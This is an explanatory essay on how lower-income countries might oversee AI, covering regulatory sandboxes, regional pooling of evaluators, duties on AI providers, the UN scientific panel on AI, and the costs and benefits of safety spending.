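A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under agreed limits. For example, a regulator might let a Kiswahili AI health service advise 500 patients at three clinics for six months. The company would hand over its records, nurses would check the advice, and the regulator would decide whether to approve the service, change the rules or stop the trial. The company gets guidance on the law, and officials see how the product performs before many people depend on it.

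The OECD cites a count of more than 60 regulatory sandboxes for AI, data and other technology worldwide by February 2025. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (Guio Español and Koenig, 2025) examines six sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand. It argues that they are useful mainly for what officials learn about the technology, more than for the innovation that governments usually advertise. This learning is especially valuable in countries that have no AI law yet, because officials can find out which existing rules need to change.

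The study is useful for designing a sandbox, but six case studies can't establish that sandboxes reduce harm. Rwanda was also the only lower-income country among them. A regulator in Brazil or Mexico can call on many more lawyers and engineers than one in Malawi, so the approach may not transfer easily.

The World Bank reports that sandboxes for financial technology cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each. A regulator with an annual budget of $1 million could therefore spend anywhere from 2.5% of it to all of it on one sandbox. The Bank also warns that a sandbox can draw staff away from ordinary supervision. If officials are passive, companies can end up shaping the rules themselves.

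A successful trial also provides little evidence about rare dangers. As in the Kenyan trial, finding no serious harm would leave the true rate uncertain. With only 500 patients, it could be as high as about 6 in 1,000. Regulators therefore need to keep collecting reports after the trial, and a company shouldn't be allowed to advertise its participation as proof of safety.

### Regional pooling

Neighbouring countries often share languages, diseases and suppliers, so they could share evaluators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests regional AI safety institutes and temporary placements that let regulators learn from technical experts. A test of AI health advice in Kiswahili would be useful in both Kenya and Tanzania, although each health ministry would still have to check the advice against its own treatment guidelines.

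Pooling could also give a foreign developer a reason to stay in small markets, but only if governments accept each other's test results. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $1.44 million a year in each of ten small countries, and each set of local tests costs $2 million. If every country insists on a separate test, the developer pays $20 million to earn $14.4 million and would do better to leave all ten. If the countries agree to accept the same tests in five languages, the developer pays only $10 million and has a reason to stay.

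Africa has the beginnings of such cooperation. Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and partners including development banks and companies, has created an Africa AI Council. The World Bank compares the council to national advisory bodies that give researchers, companies and civil society a say in AI policy. The council could help governments agree on priorities, but an advisory body can't inspect a product or fine its maker. Because companies belong to the alliance, the council would also need clear rules on conflicts of interest before it could credibly oversee them.

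Regional declarations have been easier to agree on than shared institutions. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed a declaration calling for safeguards on AI. Seventeen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had made similar commitments in August 2024. The World Bank describes both declarations as largely strategic, with no binding force.

Training is also spreading through universities. JKUAT, a public university in Kenya, reports that its AI centre became a founding member of a UN-supported network for developing AI skills, which began in Geneva in July 2026. A university could train evaluators for several countries, but governments would still need to hire them at salaries that can compete with those at banks and technology companies.

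The hardest part of pooling is deciding who pays and who has the final say. A small country may save money by relying on a larger neighbour's laboratory but lose control over what gets tested. Countries can limit this problem by sharing the technical work while each government keeps the power to approve or ban a product.

### Duties on AI providers

Providers know more about their models than any regulator in a lower-income country is likely to discover alone. Laws could require providers to test their models in the languages they support, tell foreign regulators about serious incidents, and let outsiders evaluate their systems.

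Language testing could prevent obvious dangers. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as "intravenous insecticides". A provider that sells a medical product to Tigrinya speakers should be able to find such errors before patients encounter them.

Some developers already do part of this. OpenAI has published several models' scores on a general-knowledge exam that professionals translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. An exam score shows that a model understands the language reasonably well, but not whether it gives safe advice about a child's fever.

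A duty to test products in every language could leave some languages without service. If a thorough medical test costs $50,000 per language, testing 100 languages would cost $5 million. Even a frontier developer that could afford this might block the languages with the fewest customers, as might a Kenyan start-up that could not. A more practical rule would apply only to high-risk products or to languages in which a provider has many users. Anthropic already publishes figures on Claude use by country, which shows that providers can estimate where their users are.

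Rich countries are starting to require incident reports. Once its delayed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will make providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents that occur there. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law gives a regulator in Zambia a right to see the reports. A provider that has already written a report could send a copy to regulators in every country where it sells the same product, at little extra cost.

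Copies of foreign incident reports would help most with faults that affect everyone, such as a failed filter. They would hardly help with faults that appear only in Chichewa, so a small regulator would also need a local way for nurses and patients to report mistakes. The regulator could receive more reports than it can read, so it would need an agreement on which foreign incidents are serious enough to pass on.

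Outside access is the most developed of the three practices, at least for a few governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have let American and British government institutes test models before release. But the panel finds that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Some newer methods, such as using a program to examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require deeper access.

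A health regulator in Malawi could learn a great deal from a few simple arrangements: free use of the model, a version that stays the same during the test, and notice before a major change. Providers could offer these cheaply, but they could withdraw a voluntary offer after an embarrassing result. Lower-income countries would have more secure access if the EU, California or a regional group made these arrangements a legal condition of doing business.

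These duties all work less well for open-weight models. The original developer can publish language tests before release, but the hospital or the company that adapted the model would have to monitor use and report incidents.

### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, a much larger share than Africa has in the testing network.

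The panel finds that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that adoption is far lower in the global South than in the global North. It argues that access is only part of the "AI divide". A country that relies on foreign models and data centres may be able to use AI but have little control over its safeguards or how well it fits local needs.

The panel's idea of a shared framework is fairly modest. It says there is still time to coordinate oversight and agree on common standards of evidence, so that governments can compare test results. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular discussions between developers, governments and scientists. It doesn't propose a world regulator, because its mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The panel also doesn't cover military AI.

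A common assessment from the UN's AI panel could save a small ministry from reviewing thousands of studies. But the panel can't test a product for that ministry, and its members must satisfy governments as well as scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

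Others doubt that AI needs a central institution. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that many overlapping groups can respond faster to a changing technology and that one group can succeed where another fails. It also calls for lower-income countries to have more access to standards bodies.

Overlapping forums, however, take up a lot of staff time in a small state. An official who spent three weeks a year on each of six forums would use 18 weeks, more than a third of the working year. Rival powers are also creating new forums. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). A government with few experts would do better to choose one or two forums that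 provide training or test results than to send a delegate to all of them.

Countries can also join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, which is open to countries outside Europe. Bangladesh has signalled that it intends to ratify, and Ghana and Cameroon are observers. Each country can decide how to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. That makes joining easier, but critics consider the treaty too vague to protect people reliably.

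### Does safety spending pay for itself?

Ministries may ask why they should pay for AI oversight before electricity or vaccines. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety and security make development more durable, that preventing disasters saves money, and that trust attracts users and investors.

Their evidence is mixed. They say cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Those figures can't both be right, since $4.12 billion is only about 0.15% of Africa's GDP of roughly $2.7 trillion. They also cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. That is a serious loss, but the main defence would have been ordinary cybersecurity, and testing chatbots would not have helped prevent it.

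Another of their examples is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, which they say won customers' trust through its security and institutional backing. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had detailed rules for mobile money. The case supports building a reliable product and supervising it closely, but it doesn't show that a country needs a full set of regulations first. The Bataan nuclear plant is a better example of the harm from ignoring local risks, though those risks weren't the only reason the project ended.

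Whether a safety programme pays for itself depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a major failure would cost a country $1 billion and the programme costs $5 million a year. The programme breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of failure by half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 1.5%. If it cuts the chance only to 1.9%, it saves an average of $1 million a year, which is $4 million less than it costs. Most governments don't know these probabilities, so they should be wary of anyone who promises a particular return.

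Critics of safety programmes worry that they export rich countries' priorities. A donor may pay for tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon when the health ministry wants to know whether the model misreads malaria symptoms. Kerry and colleagues note that many people in lower-income countries see AI governance as one part of using AI for development. A test designed abroad could also miss local threats, such as the panel's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

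The criticism applies more to some kinds of safety work than to others. Lower-income countries would suffer from a pandemic or a large cyberattack too, but a small regulator can add little to the research on biological weapons that American and British institutes already do. Malawi's regulator, however, is the only body likely to check a diagnostic tool on Malawian patients. Donors could therefore pay for evaluators and computing time while local health workers and officials choose what to test. The same team could later take on other risks, and the ministry would have a practical reason to pay the team's salaries after the donor leaves.
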